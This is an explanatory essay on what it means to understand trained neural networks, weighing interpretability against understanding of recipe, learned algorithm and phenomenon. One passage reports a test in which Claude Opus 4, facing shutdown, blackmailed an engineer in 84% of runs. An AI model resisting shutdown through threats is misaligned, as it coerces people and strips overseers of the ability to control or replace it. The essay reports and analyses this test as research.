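# Lack of interpretability and lack of understanding in machine learning models

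## What it means to predict, interpret and understand a trained model

Neural networks are computer models that people fit to examples instead of programming rule by rule. Many researchers say that nobody understands them, because nobody can tell in advance what a trained network will output or work out from its numbers why it gave an output. Others reply that this was equally true of older models that the field considered well understood, such as support vector machines, which score an input by its similarity to some of the training examples, and radial basis function networks, which add up bump-shaped functions centred on a set of points. They conclude that only interpretability is missing. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow, in terms they can use, how a model reaches its outputs.

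*Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as writing in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a preprint from Radboud University, treats claims of this kind as mysticism, arguing that people know the networks' mechanism because they designed and built them. The two statements contradict each other only if they are about understanding the same thing, and they may well not be.

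### Training, weights and units

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function that turns an input into a prediction using parameters, which are numbers determined from earlier data. Most of the parameters in a neural network are weights. Training is the search for good values for them.

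*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure for training a model on examples that come with the right answers. Researchers choose an architecture, which sets how many units the network has and how they connect, and a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the right answer. A learning algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, then changes the network's weights from their initial values in small steps that lower the average loss on the training examples. Finally, the researchers run the trained model on a test set of held-back examples, and if it does badly, they change the settings and train again. Performance on inputs outside the training data is called generalisation.

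This report uses "recipe" to mean what the designers write down, which is the architecture, loss function, learning rule and choice of training data. The "mechanism" is the arithmetic by which the trained model, with its weights fixed, turns an input into an output.

That arithmetic consists of one small operation, repeated. *AI Meets Plasticity* (2026), a survey, gives the standard formula for a single unit:

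a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The unit multiplies each input x by its weight w, adds up the products and a constant b (the bias), and passes the sum s through an activation function φ. If φ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the output is between 0 and 1, and one can read it as a probability. A unit with this activation function is called a logistic unit, and a single one is enough for a usable spam filter.

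### A spam filter, small and large

Suppose training has produced this filter, where each word counts as 1 if it occurs in the message and 0 if it does not:

score = 2.0 × free + 1.5 × winner − 1.0 × meeting − 1

A message with "free" and "winner" scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5, and 1/(1 + e^(−2.5)) is about 0.92. The output depends only on which of the filter's three words appear in the message, so a table with eight rows can list every possible output.

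| Words in the message | Score | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| none of the three | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| meeting | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| winner | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| free | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| winner, meeting | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| free, meeting | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| free, winner | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| free, winner, meeting | 1.5 | 0.82 |

If the mail program deletes everything above 0.9, it deletes one of the eight, and a spammer can get that one through by adding the word "meeting".

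Nobody chose the weight of 2.0 for "free"; gradient descent produced it. Suppose a user marks a message containing "free" and "meeting" as wanted, and the filter had given it 0.50. With the loss function usually used with logistic units, gradient descent changes each weight by the learning rate times (right answer − output) times the input. If the learning rate is 0.1, the change for an input of 1 is 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) × 1 = −0.05. So "free" drops to 1.95, "meeting" to −1.05 and the constant to −1.05, while "winner" stays the same because it isn't in the message. The same message now scores −0.15, which is a probability of 0.46. After many thousands of such changes, the weights more or less settle.

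Suppose the filter now has 10,000 words, each with its own weight. It still multiplies, adds and squeezes as before, but we can no longer list every case in a table, because there are 2^10,000 possible combinations of words, a number with 3,011 digits. A message that contains 150 of the listed words requires 150 additions. A clerk with a printed list of weights could finish them in about a quarter of an hour, but nobody could do them in their head.

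The clerk has run the model slowly rather than predicted its output. Here, a point prediction means saying what a model will output for one particular input without running it. With three words, anyone who sees "free" and "winner" and no "meeting" can say "spam" before doing the sum. With eighty words favoring one answer and seventy favoring the other, a reader can't predict the output at a glance unless the words in the message strongly favor one answer.

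Gambhir and colleagues take it as an axiom that machine-learned models are "no different than classical models, except in size", and the two filters support this. In a footnote, they exclude models so large that the model itself becomes a physical system to study, which is perhaps where the axiom is hardest to defend. However, adding layers changes a model in a way that lengthening a list of words does not.

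In a layered network, the outputs of some units serve as inputs to others. Suppose that genuine notices contain both "password" and "reset" or neither, and that spam contains exactly one of the two. No single unit can sort these messages. Its score would have to be negative when both words are absent, so b < 0; positive for each word alone, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0; and negative for the pair, so w₁ + w₂ + b < 0. Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, hence w₁ + w₂ + b > −b > 0, which contradicts the last condition. Adding two intermediate units solves the problem if each unit switches on when its score is above zero. Unit A computes password + reset − 0.5 and switches on if at least one word is present; unit B computes password + reset − 1.5 and switches on only if both are; the output unit computes A − B − 0.5.

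Units between the input and output, such as A and B, are called hidden units. We can say what A and B stand for only because somebody designed them by hand. Training lowers the loss without labeling what any unit stands for, and a large modern network has billions of weights.

### Lipton's three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noted that people called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished three properties that had all been called transparency.

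Simulatability is the strictest property, requiring that a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The three-word filter has this property. The large filter lacks it, or mostly does, because Lipton notes that a large model may need little work for a single prediction. A decision tree can have a vast number of branches but use only a few for any one case, and the large filter has 10,000 weights but needs only 150 additions. Lipton grants that "reasonable" time is subjective, but human capacity is limited enough that disagreement about it can span only a few orders of magnitude.

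Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. The large filter meets this requirement fairly well. A weight of 2.0 on "free" means that the word multiplies the odds of spam by e², about 7.4, whatever else the message contains, and the other 9,999 words' weights can be read the same way. Lipton warns against relying on such readings. In his example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. In the filter, the weight on "winner" might halve if "lottery" were added to the word list and the two words usually occurred together, even if the messages stayed the same.

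Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Linear models only weight their inputs and add them. The spam filter counts as one because its final squeeze does not change the order of the scores. For linear models, researchers know the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data that nobody has collected yet. For a logistic filter, this strictly holds only with a small penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the weights grow forever if some choice of weights separates spam from the rest perfectly. Deep networks, which have many layers, had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. Their training methods worked, but researchers did not understand how and could not guarantee beforehand that the methods would work on a new problem.

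Lipton doubted the common view that linear models are more interpretable than deep ones. He accepted that they are more algorithmically transparent, but a bulky linear model can be harder to simulate than a compact network. In the examples above, the password network has nine parameters and the large filter has 10,001. Linear models can also be less decomposable, because they often need heavily engineered inputs to match a deep network's accuracy, and those inputs are hard to make sense of. A deep network can work from nearly raw data. The published version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* cites a case in which linear models came close to the performance of recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) only by using such engineered inputs.

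Lipton's point about simulatability seems right. His point about decomposability is weaker than it appears, because raw data make only the inputs of a deep network readable, and his definition also requires readable parameters and calculations. Either way, as he advises, anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense.

### Five things one may fail to understand

"Understand" needs the same care. Much of the confusion arises because the thing being understood can be any of at least five different things.

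A person may fail to understand the recipe for making a model. For the spam filter, the recipe is a single logistic unit, a loss function, gradient descent and a set of messages that users have marked. Hardly anyone claims that people lack this understanding. The blogger Gyges argues in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that people understand the mathematics for making networks, since somebody had to write it as code, but that in most of the ways that matter they do not understand how the networks do what they do.

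The learning process, as distinct from the recipe, is the path the weights take from their initial to their final values, together with any regularities that appear along the way. A person can know the recipe completely and not understand benign overfitting, in which a network fits even the noise in its training examples but still generalises well.

The learned algorithm is a description of the steps and representations a trained model uses to do its task, at a higher level than the arithmetic. For the password network, one such description is "check for at least one of the words, check for both, subtract", which is more useful to a reader than the nine numbers. For the large spam filter, it might be "weigh the vocabulary of prizes against the vocabulary of office life", if the weights happen to group that way. If they don't, the list of weights could be the shortest description there is,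 and someone looking for a learned algorithm would find only the mechanism.

Someone whose email has vanished wants to know why the filter deleted that particular message. Even for the large filter, this is fairly easy to answer, because one can rank the 150 contributions to the score and read off the top few. Such a ranking is harder to obtain for a deep network. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) nevertheless argue in *What is Interpretability?* that an explanation is always available. Their example is an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The classification can be deduced from a list of all the network's weights and connections, together with the numbers that encode the image, and this deduction satisfies a standard account of explanation in the philosophy of science. They argue that complexity makes the explanation hard to understand, and that interpretation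 means turning it into one that people understand better.

Finally, one may fail to understand the phenomenon being modeled, such as spam or pneumonia. Lipton describes a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. Presumably these patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A doctor could understand every weight in that model and still form the dangerous belief that asthma itself lowers the risk of death.

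The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks that a model nobody understands can still teach people about the world. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* quotes her view that understanding phenomena does not require simple and transparent models. Gambhir and colleagues use "explainability" only for connecting a model to knowledge of its subject, and they hold that this requires some interpretability first. Their view is closer to Sullivan's than it may seem, because they accept a partial interpretation, which can come from probing how the model responds under different conditions.

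The mechanism is not on the list because anyone who has the model's weights has all of it. The Radboud preprint and its opponents disagree about whether having the mechanism already amounts to understanding the model.

Philosophers have made similar distinctions, mostly two-way, under the heading of opacity, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) collects them. The idea goes back to Paul Humphreys, who wrote in 2004 that many computer simulations are opaque because most of their steps are not open to inspection and verification. That description fits the large spam filter reasonably well. A program can also be a black box because its owner keeps it secret, as with COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending. Its documentation suggests that it is not complex enough to be a black box otherwise. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity,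 so it plays no part in this dispute.

Boge, Søgaard, and Stein and Raidl each distinguish two kinds of opacity in neural networks. Boge separates opacity about how a deep network learns (h-opacity) from opacity about what it learns (w-opacity). In Søgaard's training-opacity, experts cannot say on inspection how the training data led to the parameters, and in inference-opacity, they cannot say why a given input yields a given output. Stein and Raidl define learning opacity as a lack of understanding of how the weights change in training and of the phenomena that result, and prediction opacity as not knowing what real-world patterns the trained function encodes.

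Boge's "how", Søgaard's training-opacity, and Stein and Raidl's learning opacity, one from each pair, all concern the learning process, as does Lipton's lack of algorithmic transparency. Søgaard asks only how the data produced the parameters, whereas Stein and Raidl also include how fast training converges and what kind of minimum it reaches. They attribute the difficulty to the complex dynamics of training.

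The remaining halves correspond less closely. Inference-opacity concerns single outputs when taken case by case and the learned algorithm when taken in general. Boge's "what" opacity and prediction opacity concern the learned algorithm but also extend towards the phenomenon, because a pattern in the world is more than a step in a computation. An author who says that a network is opaque in what it has learned may therefore be referring to single outputs, the learned algorithm or the phenomenon, and evidence that one is opaque need not be evidence that the others are.

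A model is unpredictable, in the sense used here, if even an expert has to run it to find out what it will do with a new input. The large spam filter is unpredictable for all but the lopsided messages, yet its recipe is known and, given the small penalty on large weights, there is a proof of where its training ends up. Its unpredictability therefore doesn't by itself show that we lack an understanding of its recipe or its learning process. For trained models in general, which of the five does an unpredictable input-output mapping show that we don't understand: the recipe, the learning process, the learned algorithm, the reason for a single output, or the phenomenon?

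## The view that a known mechanism is already understood

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, a Radboud preprint from May 2026, Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel argue that the unpredictability of neural networks does not mean that people fail to understand them. In their view, people know a network's structure because they built it, and they know its purpose and the mathematical function they want it to approximate because they supply the inputs and the target outputs. The network's behavior may still surprise them, but Guest and her colleagues argue that every computational system, "from pendulums to databases", behaves in ways that nobody can predict or control, and that experts understand those systems anyway.

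Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel call the opposing view mysterianism, a name from the philosophy of mind for the idea that humans cannot understand the human mind. The idea may have some merit there, since nobody built the mind. They think it is a blunder to apply it to a machine that people assembled from parts they chose.

### From one unit to many

Their most direct argument starts with logistic regression, the standard statistical method behind the three-word spam filter. Statisticians understand the method, and each unit in a network does more or less the same arithmetic. The preprint asks what difference it makes "when there are many hundreds or thousands" of units, in a passage that Alon Zakai quotes in a reply on his blog, kripken.

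If understanding a network means being able to say what happens at each step and why it follows from the step before, then understanding one unit carries over to many. Adding units adds no new kind of operation, so someone who can check the sum in one unit can check all the others, given enough time.

It does not carry over to what the units compute together. Three units together can sort the password messages, but no single unit can, and you can't tell from the formula for unit A that subtracting B from A picks out the messages with exactly one of the two words. Zakai bases his reply on this, arguing that people know a network's goal and its arithmetic but not the algorithm in between. He doesn't consider the preprint's definition of understanding wrong, but he thinks scientists also use others.

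### The comparison with a database

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel accept that people don't understand the data stored or compressed inside networks. They compare a network to a database, which only stores data. If an archive scans its paper documents and lets readers search them with a query language such as SQL, the documents contain what is worth understanding, and nobody wonders about the paper or SQL.

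On this account, the main change over the decades is the amount of data. A thread about *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* on the Italian mailing list Nexa quotes the preprint's figures: nine thousand data points in 1988, the 14 million of the image collection ImageNet in 2018, and nearly all the human data on the internet in 2025. In the same thread, Daniela Tafani paraphrases the preprint's conclusion that fitting a statistical model can show how variables relate and whether the relation is statistically significant, but does not explain the data. A billion logistic regressions explain no more than one, and explaining the data requires a scientific theory of whatever produced it.

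This seems right as a claim about the phenomenon. A doctor could not learn from the pneumonia model's weights how hospitals had treated the asthma patients. It remains open whether everything else that people find obscure about a network is also data.

Antonio, a member of the list, objected that a database finds one record among 14 million in an instant, whereas even his toy language model, with 260,000 numbers, took millions of calculations to train and runs thousands of matrix multiplications to produce an answer. He concluded that large networks are comprehensible but not reproducible, because hardly anyone can afford to repeat the training. But his objection is about the amount of computation, and a very slow search does not stop a system from being a database.

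A more serious problem with the comparison is that nobody wrote the network's query language. People wrote SQL separately from the records, and anyone can read the manual. In a network, the same trained weights hold the stored information and determine how the network uses it. Zakai imagines a chess database that stores positions along with the winner of each game. Its developer then adds a hidden rule for positions that are not on file. The system tries every move, two moves deep, and reports a win if all the lines end in a win for the same player, and a draw otherwise. A user could memorize every record and still not know what the system will report about a new position, because the rule isn't in the records.

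Similarly, the large spam filter can't return a single message from its training data, yet it gives a probability for messages that nobody has ever sent. That probability depends on how training compressed the old messages into 10,001 numbers. One can call the contents of a network compressed data, as Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel do, and still not understand how the data was compressed.

### Milder versions

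In *Why do some people hate neural networks/deep learning?*, Sebastian Raschka makes the weaker claim that a neural network is no more a black box than a kernel SVM or a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. He finds backpropagation, the procedure that works out how a change in each weight would change the error, easier to explain than kernel methods. He also sympathizes with bioscientists who like single decision trees. They often want to find a drug among a million compounds, which requires accurate predictions, but they also want to know which parts of a molecule interact with the protein, and a tree lets them see how it reached a prediction.

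Whether the comparison between networks and SVMs holds depends on what people could say about SVMs. Even if it holds, it shows only that the two are understood equally well, so a pessimist could accept it and conclude that nobody understands kernel SVMs either. Backpropagation is easy to explain, but that explanation covers only the training procedure.

The blog Bayesian Investor made a more ambitious case in 2017. It put most of the difficulty of understanding a trained network down to the complexity of the information the network encodes, and the rest down to designers who were not trying to make it understandable. The tax code is hard to understand for much the same reasons. An explanation of any single decision is available, and it looks like this, continued for 20 or 1,000 more terms:

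0.79316x + 0.020733(0.85298y + 0.00555x + 0.24759z) + …

The post suggests that people reject such explanations because they want one that uses ordinary language without losing information, contains no arbitrary-looking numbers, and is short enough to hold in mind. A prisoner denied parole by a network could at least check that every factor in the formula was more or less sensible to consider. The post contrasts this with human judges, whose decisions supposedly depend on how long ago they last ate, although a commenter pointed to a critique of that finding.

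This is probably the clearest statement of the idea that only interpretability is missing, but the formula makes networks look simpler than they are. The terms shown simplify to 0.7933x + 0.0177y + 0.0051z, which anyone can read the same way as the spam filter. Real networks don't simplify like this, because each layer passes its sums through an activation function before the next layer uses them. In one common design, each unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. For such a network, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant does reproduce any single output exactly, so the post is right about the prisoner's own case. But the coefficients can change when the inputs change enough to switch a unit on or off, so the formula for one prisoner may be wrong for the next. A large network can have an enormous number of these formulas.

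*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 post, also attributes the difficulty to the subject matter. Anything that predicted human writing as well as a large language model does would have to capture a great deal about the world, and people would struggle to read it whatever its parts were. Grids of numbers are more convenient than the known alternatives because a researcher can copy them exactly, stop the calculation anywhere and repeat it. If engineers stored the weights as physical properties of a circuit, or worked with living tissue, measuring even one connection might take considerable work. These are good reasons not to blame matrices, but they don't show that anyone understands what is in them, and the post itself acknowledges that researchers have not worked out what most of the weights in large models do.

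The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues more narrowly that neural networks are not literally "black boxes", because the people who build them know so much about their insides. The phrase usually means a device that turns inputs into outputs without showing how. In a 2016 talk, *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, Tal Yarkoni criticized a "mysterian" view of networks and was surprised to hear it from people who plainly understood a lot about them. He advised spending less effort on what information a network contains and more on its architecture and algorithms. That may be good advice, but it leaves the question of what information a network contains unanswered.

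### What the target function leaves open

People know a network's architecture, purpose and target function before training starts, when its outputs are still noise. That knowledge is therefore not enough to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, or a good one from a bad one, without the final weights.

The target function seems to come closest to describing what a network has learned, but people rarely have the whole function. They have its values on the training examples, and many different functions can agree on those. Suppose that "free" and "winner" always occur together or not at all in the training messages. One filter gives "free" a weight of 3.5 and ignores "winner", another does the reverse, and both have a constant of −1. Both output 0.92 for every training message that contains the pair and 0.27 for every other. If a new message contains only "free", the first filter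 outputs 0.92 and deletes it, while the second outputs 0.27 and lets it through.

With a logistic filter, one can predict how training will set the two words' weights. If the loss includes a small penalty on the squares of the weights, the two weights must end up equal. With 1.75 each, the filter gives the new message 0.68. This prediction depends on the rest of the training recipe, and knowing the target outputs would not have been enough to make it. With a deep network, the result can also depend on the random starting weights, so the same recipe and examples can produce networks that disagree on new inputs. The network's size also affects the result. Zakai points out that larger networks trained on the same chess games often play better.

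Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel could reply that nobody needs to infer the learned function from the target, because the weights specify it completely. That is true, but the argument then depends only on having the mechanism, and the target is irrelevant to it. A person can have the formula for a function and not know where it differs from the function they wanted. Someone deciding whether to trust a spam filter or a parole model usually needs to know where those differences are.

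The claim that we designed and built the networks has the same ambiguity. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says "we did not design these systems", which are grown from data. Gyges likewise describes gradient descent as a search, in which he sets the problem and the computer finds a solution. Both sides can agree that people designed the training procedure and gradient descent set the weights, so calling the networks "built" doesn't settle the disagreement.

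Guest herself has written about people making something without understanding it. *Modern Alchemy*, a 2025 paper on cognitive science by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, describes how Europeans spent centuries trying to copy Chinese porcelain, in effect searching through ingredients and methods for a product with the right properties. Florence had a soft-paste porcelain by about 1575. The alchemist Johann Böttger made true porcelain in Saxony in 1708, and Josiah Spode added the ash of cattle bones to get bone china in 1794. All of them wanted something white, fine and translucent, but they arrived at different materials. Knowing their goal therefore does not tell us what each product was made of, and Böttger could make true porcelain without knowing much of its chemistry.

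The paper uses the story to criticise "makeism", a family of views that includes the idea that we can explain cognition if we remake it in a computer. This doesn't contradict the later preprint, because a network, unlike the mind, is an artifact, although the porcelain in the story is an artifact too.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that large language models are not mysterious black boxes, because people designed and built them and know their operating principle, which is to optimise the prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word). He concedes that the steps behind an output are hard to retrace, but he thinks this principle sufficiently explains what the models do, so he sees no need to credit them with intelligence. However, the same principle applies to a language model that can multiply two large numbers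 and to one that can't. It explains why both produce plausible text, but not why only one of them can do the multiplication.

### Who gains from the mystery

Anyone who claims that people understand networks has to explain why so many experts say otherwise. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel offer an error theory, an account of why people hold a false belief. In their view, these experts are not using "understanding" as a technical term, and the industry has taken over the word to sell artificial intelligence by mystifying it.

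Eryk Salvaggio's main example in *The Black Box Myth* (2025) is a test in which Anthropic cast its model Claude Opus 4 as an assistant at a fictional company. The model received emails from an engineer who planned to shut it down and who appeared to be cheating on his spouse. The setup left it two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown, and 84% of the completions were blackmail. Salvaggio objects that news coverage describing a black box inside superhuman models invites readers to imagine hidden moral reasoning. He says the opaque part is how the weights link words, and that a model given the opening of a drama will continue it.

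In a short summary of the essay, Salvaggio writes that we know why models produce the text they do, because "it's the data", and that we just don't know the precise mechanism. By "mechanism" he must mean the learned algorithm, because the arithmetic is known. He calls the result unsurprising, but his explanation, while plausible, is loose and would have fitted about as well if the figure had been 40%.

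He is more convincing on secrecy. A company could publish its system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before the user's text, and say what data it trained on and how it chose them. When Elon Musk's chatbot Grok came out, much of its distinctive character came from a line in its system prompt telling it to give "truthful and based insights", which people could learn without studying the model's neurons. *When the black box problem becomes the default message*, a 2026 post, reports a related argument by the sociologist Alondra Nelson that the industry seems to deliberately blur what nobody can know about AI with what companies know and withhold. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, likewise separates deliberate secrecy from technical complexity and from the audience's lack of expertise.

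None of this bears much on whether the claim is true. A speaker's motive can make their testimony uninformative, but it doesn't by itself make it evidence against what they say. Hearing a statement multiplies the odds that it is true by the chance that the speaker would make it if it were true, divided by the chance that they would make it if it were false. If a chief executive would say "we do not understand our models" nine times out of ten whether or not it was true, that ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The odds would fall only if executives were more likely to say it when it was false, and a wish to impress investors doesn't by itself give them a reason to do that.

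People can also profit from claiming that models are understood. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. The firm was responding to calls for AI safety guidelines. Interpretability researchers at the leading laboratories publicly rejected its claim.

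Salvaggio grants that, at least in the context of research on the inner workings of AI systems, Dario Amodei was accurate when he wrote that Anthropic does not understand how its creations work. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning with no obvious reason to add to its mystique, took a similar view in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He wrote that if we were given a perfect neural network, testing might show that it worked, but finding out how would take another stage of scientific discovery.

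## The view that the learned algorithm is not understood

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei writes that AI developers do not understand how their own creations work. He contrasts a language model with a video game character, which speaks a line because somebody programmed it to. When a language model summarizes a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it picks one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake in a task it usually gets right. Amodei compares training to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, and developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the learning algorithm, but neither can predict the exact structure that results or easily explain it afterwards.

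Amodei calls this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which is doubtful. Gyges points out that people don't know the exact molecular mechanisms of many medicines, and Böttger made his porcelain without knowing much chemistry. But the claim that people don't understand the algorithms AI models learn can be true even if such ignorance has precedents.

Gyges is more exact about what is not known. People know that a network consists of matrices (grids of numbers) stacked in a fairly simple way, that gradient descent adjusts them, and what objective they are trained for. They don't know, in any deep way, what training has put into the matrices. He once asked a chatbot for a poem about bees in trochaic hexameter and got one. He knows that it wrote the poem because he asked and that its training data contained poems and text about bees, but he doesn't know what in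 the matrices produced the poem. He accepts that a language model is literally a bundle of statistics about words, but he compares this to saying that rivers are just water, which tells him almost nothing about any given river.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives what is probably the best reason for calling the difficulty of reading networks a lack of understanding as well as a lack of interpretability. To find out how a mechanical clock works, you open it and see what the parts are, what each one does and how together they move the hands. Somebody could write out a language model as a single formula, correct in every detail, but the formula alone would not explain why the model behaves as it does in a particular context. Millière and Buckner call it the "Re-description Fallacy" to think that a phrase like "matrix multiplication" or "next-token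 prediction" settles what goes on inside a model. If understanding how something works means following how it gets from input to output, then nobody understands how a model works when nobody can follow those steps.

That argument depends on its first premise. A statistician who can compute every output may not accept that premise, and might ask what she still doesn't understand.

### Marr's three levels

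The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) proposed that an information-processing system needs to be explained at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to AI and uses some of his examples, including a cash register.

| Level | Question | Cash register | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and why that one? | Addition, because the order of the items must not change the total | The training objective, such as predicting the next token |
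| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | For example, decimal digits with carrying, or binary fractions | The learned algorithm |
| Implementation | What carries out those steps? | Gears or transistors | Weights, matrix multiplications and chips |

The middle row can matter even in a machine this simple. A tenth of a dollar can't be written exactly as a binary fraction, just as a third can't be written exactly as a decimal. A register that stores dollars as ordinary binary fractions and adds ten 10-cent items one after another gets 0.9999999999999999. If its program gives a discount when the total reaches $1, the customer doesn't get it. A register that counts whole cents doesn't have this problem, although it has the same purpose and may contain the same chip.

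In his June 2026 reply to *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Alon Zakai uses Marr's levels to locate the disagreement. The preprint's claims about a network's purpose and target function concern the top level, and its claims about known structure concern the bottom one. Zakai accepts both sets of claims, but says that people do not know the algorithms at the middle level, and that researchers mean these algorithms when they say they don't understand a network. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) make much the same division in *Understanding Large Language Models*. They say that people understand the hardware very well and that the software fully defines the matrix multiplications, but that the procedure behind a network's decisions gets harder to understand as the number of parameters grows.

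Zakai may concede too much about how well we know the problem a model solves. Keller and Eisenmann write only that "we tend to think" we should know it, because we specified the objective. Evolution's objectives are as simple as staying alive and reproducing, yet they led animals to defend territory and form social bonds. A network trained only to predict text could likewise come to pursue intermediate objectives that nobody specified.

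Still, one can learn a lot from the training objective alone. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and others, who reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is common text, even in tasks where this ought to make no difference. McCoy's group asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. It also decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the solution was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

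Defenders of the preprint could fairly cite this as understanding gained at the top level, without looking inside the model. But the prediction was about which answers would be harder, and it did not explain how GPT-4 arrives at any of them. A program that counted letters one at a time would do about as well with 29 letters as with 30, so the result is evidence against that algorithm but does not identify another.

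### Two chess engines

Zakai's main example is a chess engine made of ordinary code that people wrote. Suppose you have bet money on a game against one. You know that its goal is to win and that it runs on a laptop in front of you, but these facts don't help much, except that you could switch the laptop off. Knowing how the engine chooses its moves would help.

Suppose two chess engines run on identical laptops. One searches three turns deep, counting each player's turn separately, and picks the line that leaves it with the most valuable pieces. With about 30 legal moves a turn, it examines about 30³ = 27,000 lines. You can beat it by offering a pawn that, if taken, lets you capture its queen on the fourth turn whatever it does. The engine's search covers taking the pawn, your reply and its next move, but not your capture of the queen, so it takes the pawn.

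The other engine looks up its moves instead of searching. It has millions of positions from old games on file, each with a good move. Your trap may well be on file, with a move that leaves the pawn alone. You can beat this engine by playing odd moves early on. Ten turns with 30 choices each make about 590 trillion sequences, and even though many of them lead to the same position, the file can cover only a tiny fraction of the positions. Once the game reaches a position that is not on file, the engine has no stored move to play and soon blunders. Odd moves work far less well against the searching engine, because it works out each position afresh.

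Someone who knows only the top and bottom levels can't choose between the two plans, because the engines are the same at both levels. The engines' past results might not help either, because both could have made the same moves in every game if they had played only well-known openings against careful opponents.

A person can work out part of a learned algorithm by observing the system's behavior. Zakai notes that one can estimate a chess engine's search depth by watching how it plays, and Ku and colleagues recommend the same approach for language models, inferring their representations from patterns of error as psychologists do with people. Not understanding the algorithm is therefore not quite the same as being unable to read the weights. However, a few games are not enough to establish that an engine never searches deeper in some special kind of position.

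Zakai gives another example with more at stake, an app that adds up carbohydrates and vitamins for people with diabetes or other medical conditions. He wouldn't use such an app without knowing whether it relies on a table of values that experts have checked, and whether it allows for nutrients that inhibit the absorption of others.

For these programs, at least someone made the choices and could explain them. People give a chess network positions and the right answers, but they don't specify whether it should memorize or calculate, or how many turns ahead it should look, so no programmer can explain those choices.

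### Many units and compressed data

Zakai's chess example complicates the preprint's argument from one unit to many. A single logistic unit can't pick out the legal moves in a chess position, let alone play well, but networks of such units play at expert level. Enough units together can in principle carry out any algorithm, so knowing the arithmetic of each unit doesn't show which algorithm a given network carries out. He compares this to physics, where knowing how single particles move did not let people understand large collections of them.

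The argument is sound, but it depends less on the enormous range of possible algorithms than Zakai suggests. A laptop can also run any algorithm, and people understand many of the programs on their laptops. The network's algorithm is not understood because training selected it and nobody wrote it down. Zakai says it is an open question how much of the range training can reach. If training could reach only simple statistical rules, there would be far fewer candidates, but somebody would still have to find out which of them a network had learned.

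He replies to the database comparison that the data does not determine how a network compresses it. He borrows an illustration from the writer Ted Chiang, who imagined a text file containing a million examples of arithmetic. An ordinary compression program would shrink the file by exploiting repeated strings of characters. Working out the rules of arithmetic and storing a calculator program instead would probably shrink it much further. Both methods can reproduce all the original examples, but only the calculator program can work out a sum that was never in the file. As with the chess database and its hidden rule, the stored examples don't determine what happens with a new one.

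Chess data can be compressed in the same two ways. A network could reduce each position to a count of the pieces, with 3 points for a knight and 5 for a rook. This compresses the data drastically, since any two boards with the same pieces get the same score wherever the pieces stand. The same rule also applies to positions that were not in the training data, which is why Zakai thinks that describing how the network compresses its games amounts to describing its learned algorithm.

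If he is right, and if the compressed data that Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel say people don't understand includes the manner of compression, then they already accept that people don't understand the learned algorithm. The only remaining dispute is whether this counts as not understanding *the network*. They could avoid this conclusion only by arguing that the compression is as uninteresting as the paper in an archive, which the chess engines make hard to believe.

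### Whether both sides can be right

Zakai thinks that understanding, in the ordinary sense of the word, comes in degrees, and that the more people learn about how an engine picks its moves, the better they understand it. He concedes that knowing a system's goal and its arithmetic is a fundamental kind of understanding, one that doesn't require knowing every detail or predicting everything the system will do. He also agrees with the preprint's criticism of hype, and he thinks it is unsound to infer that networks might be conscious from our ignorance about them.

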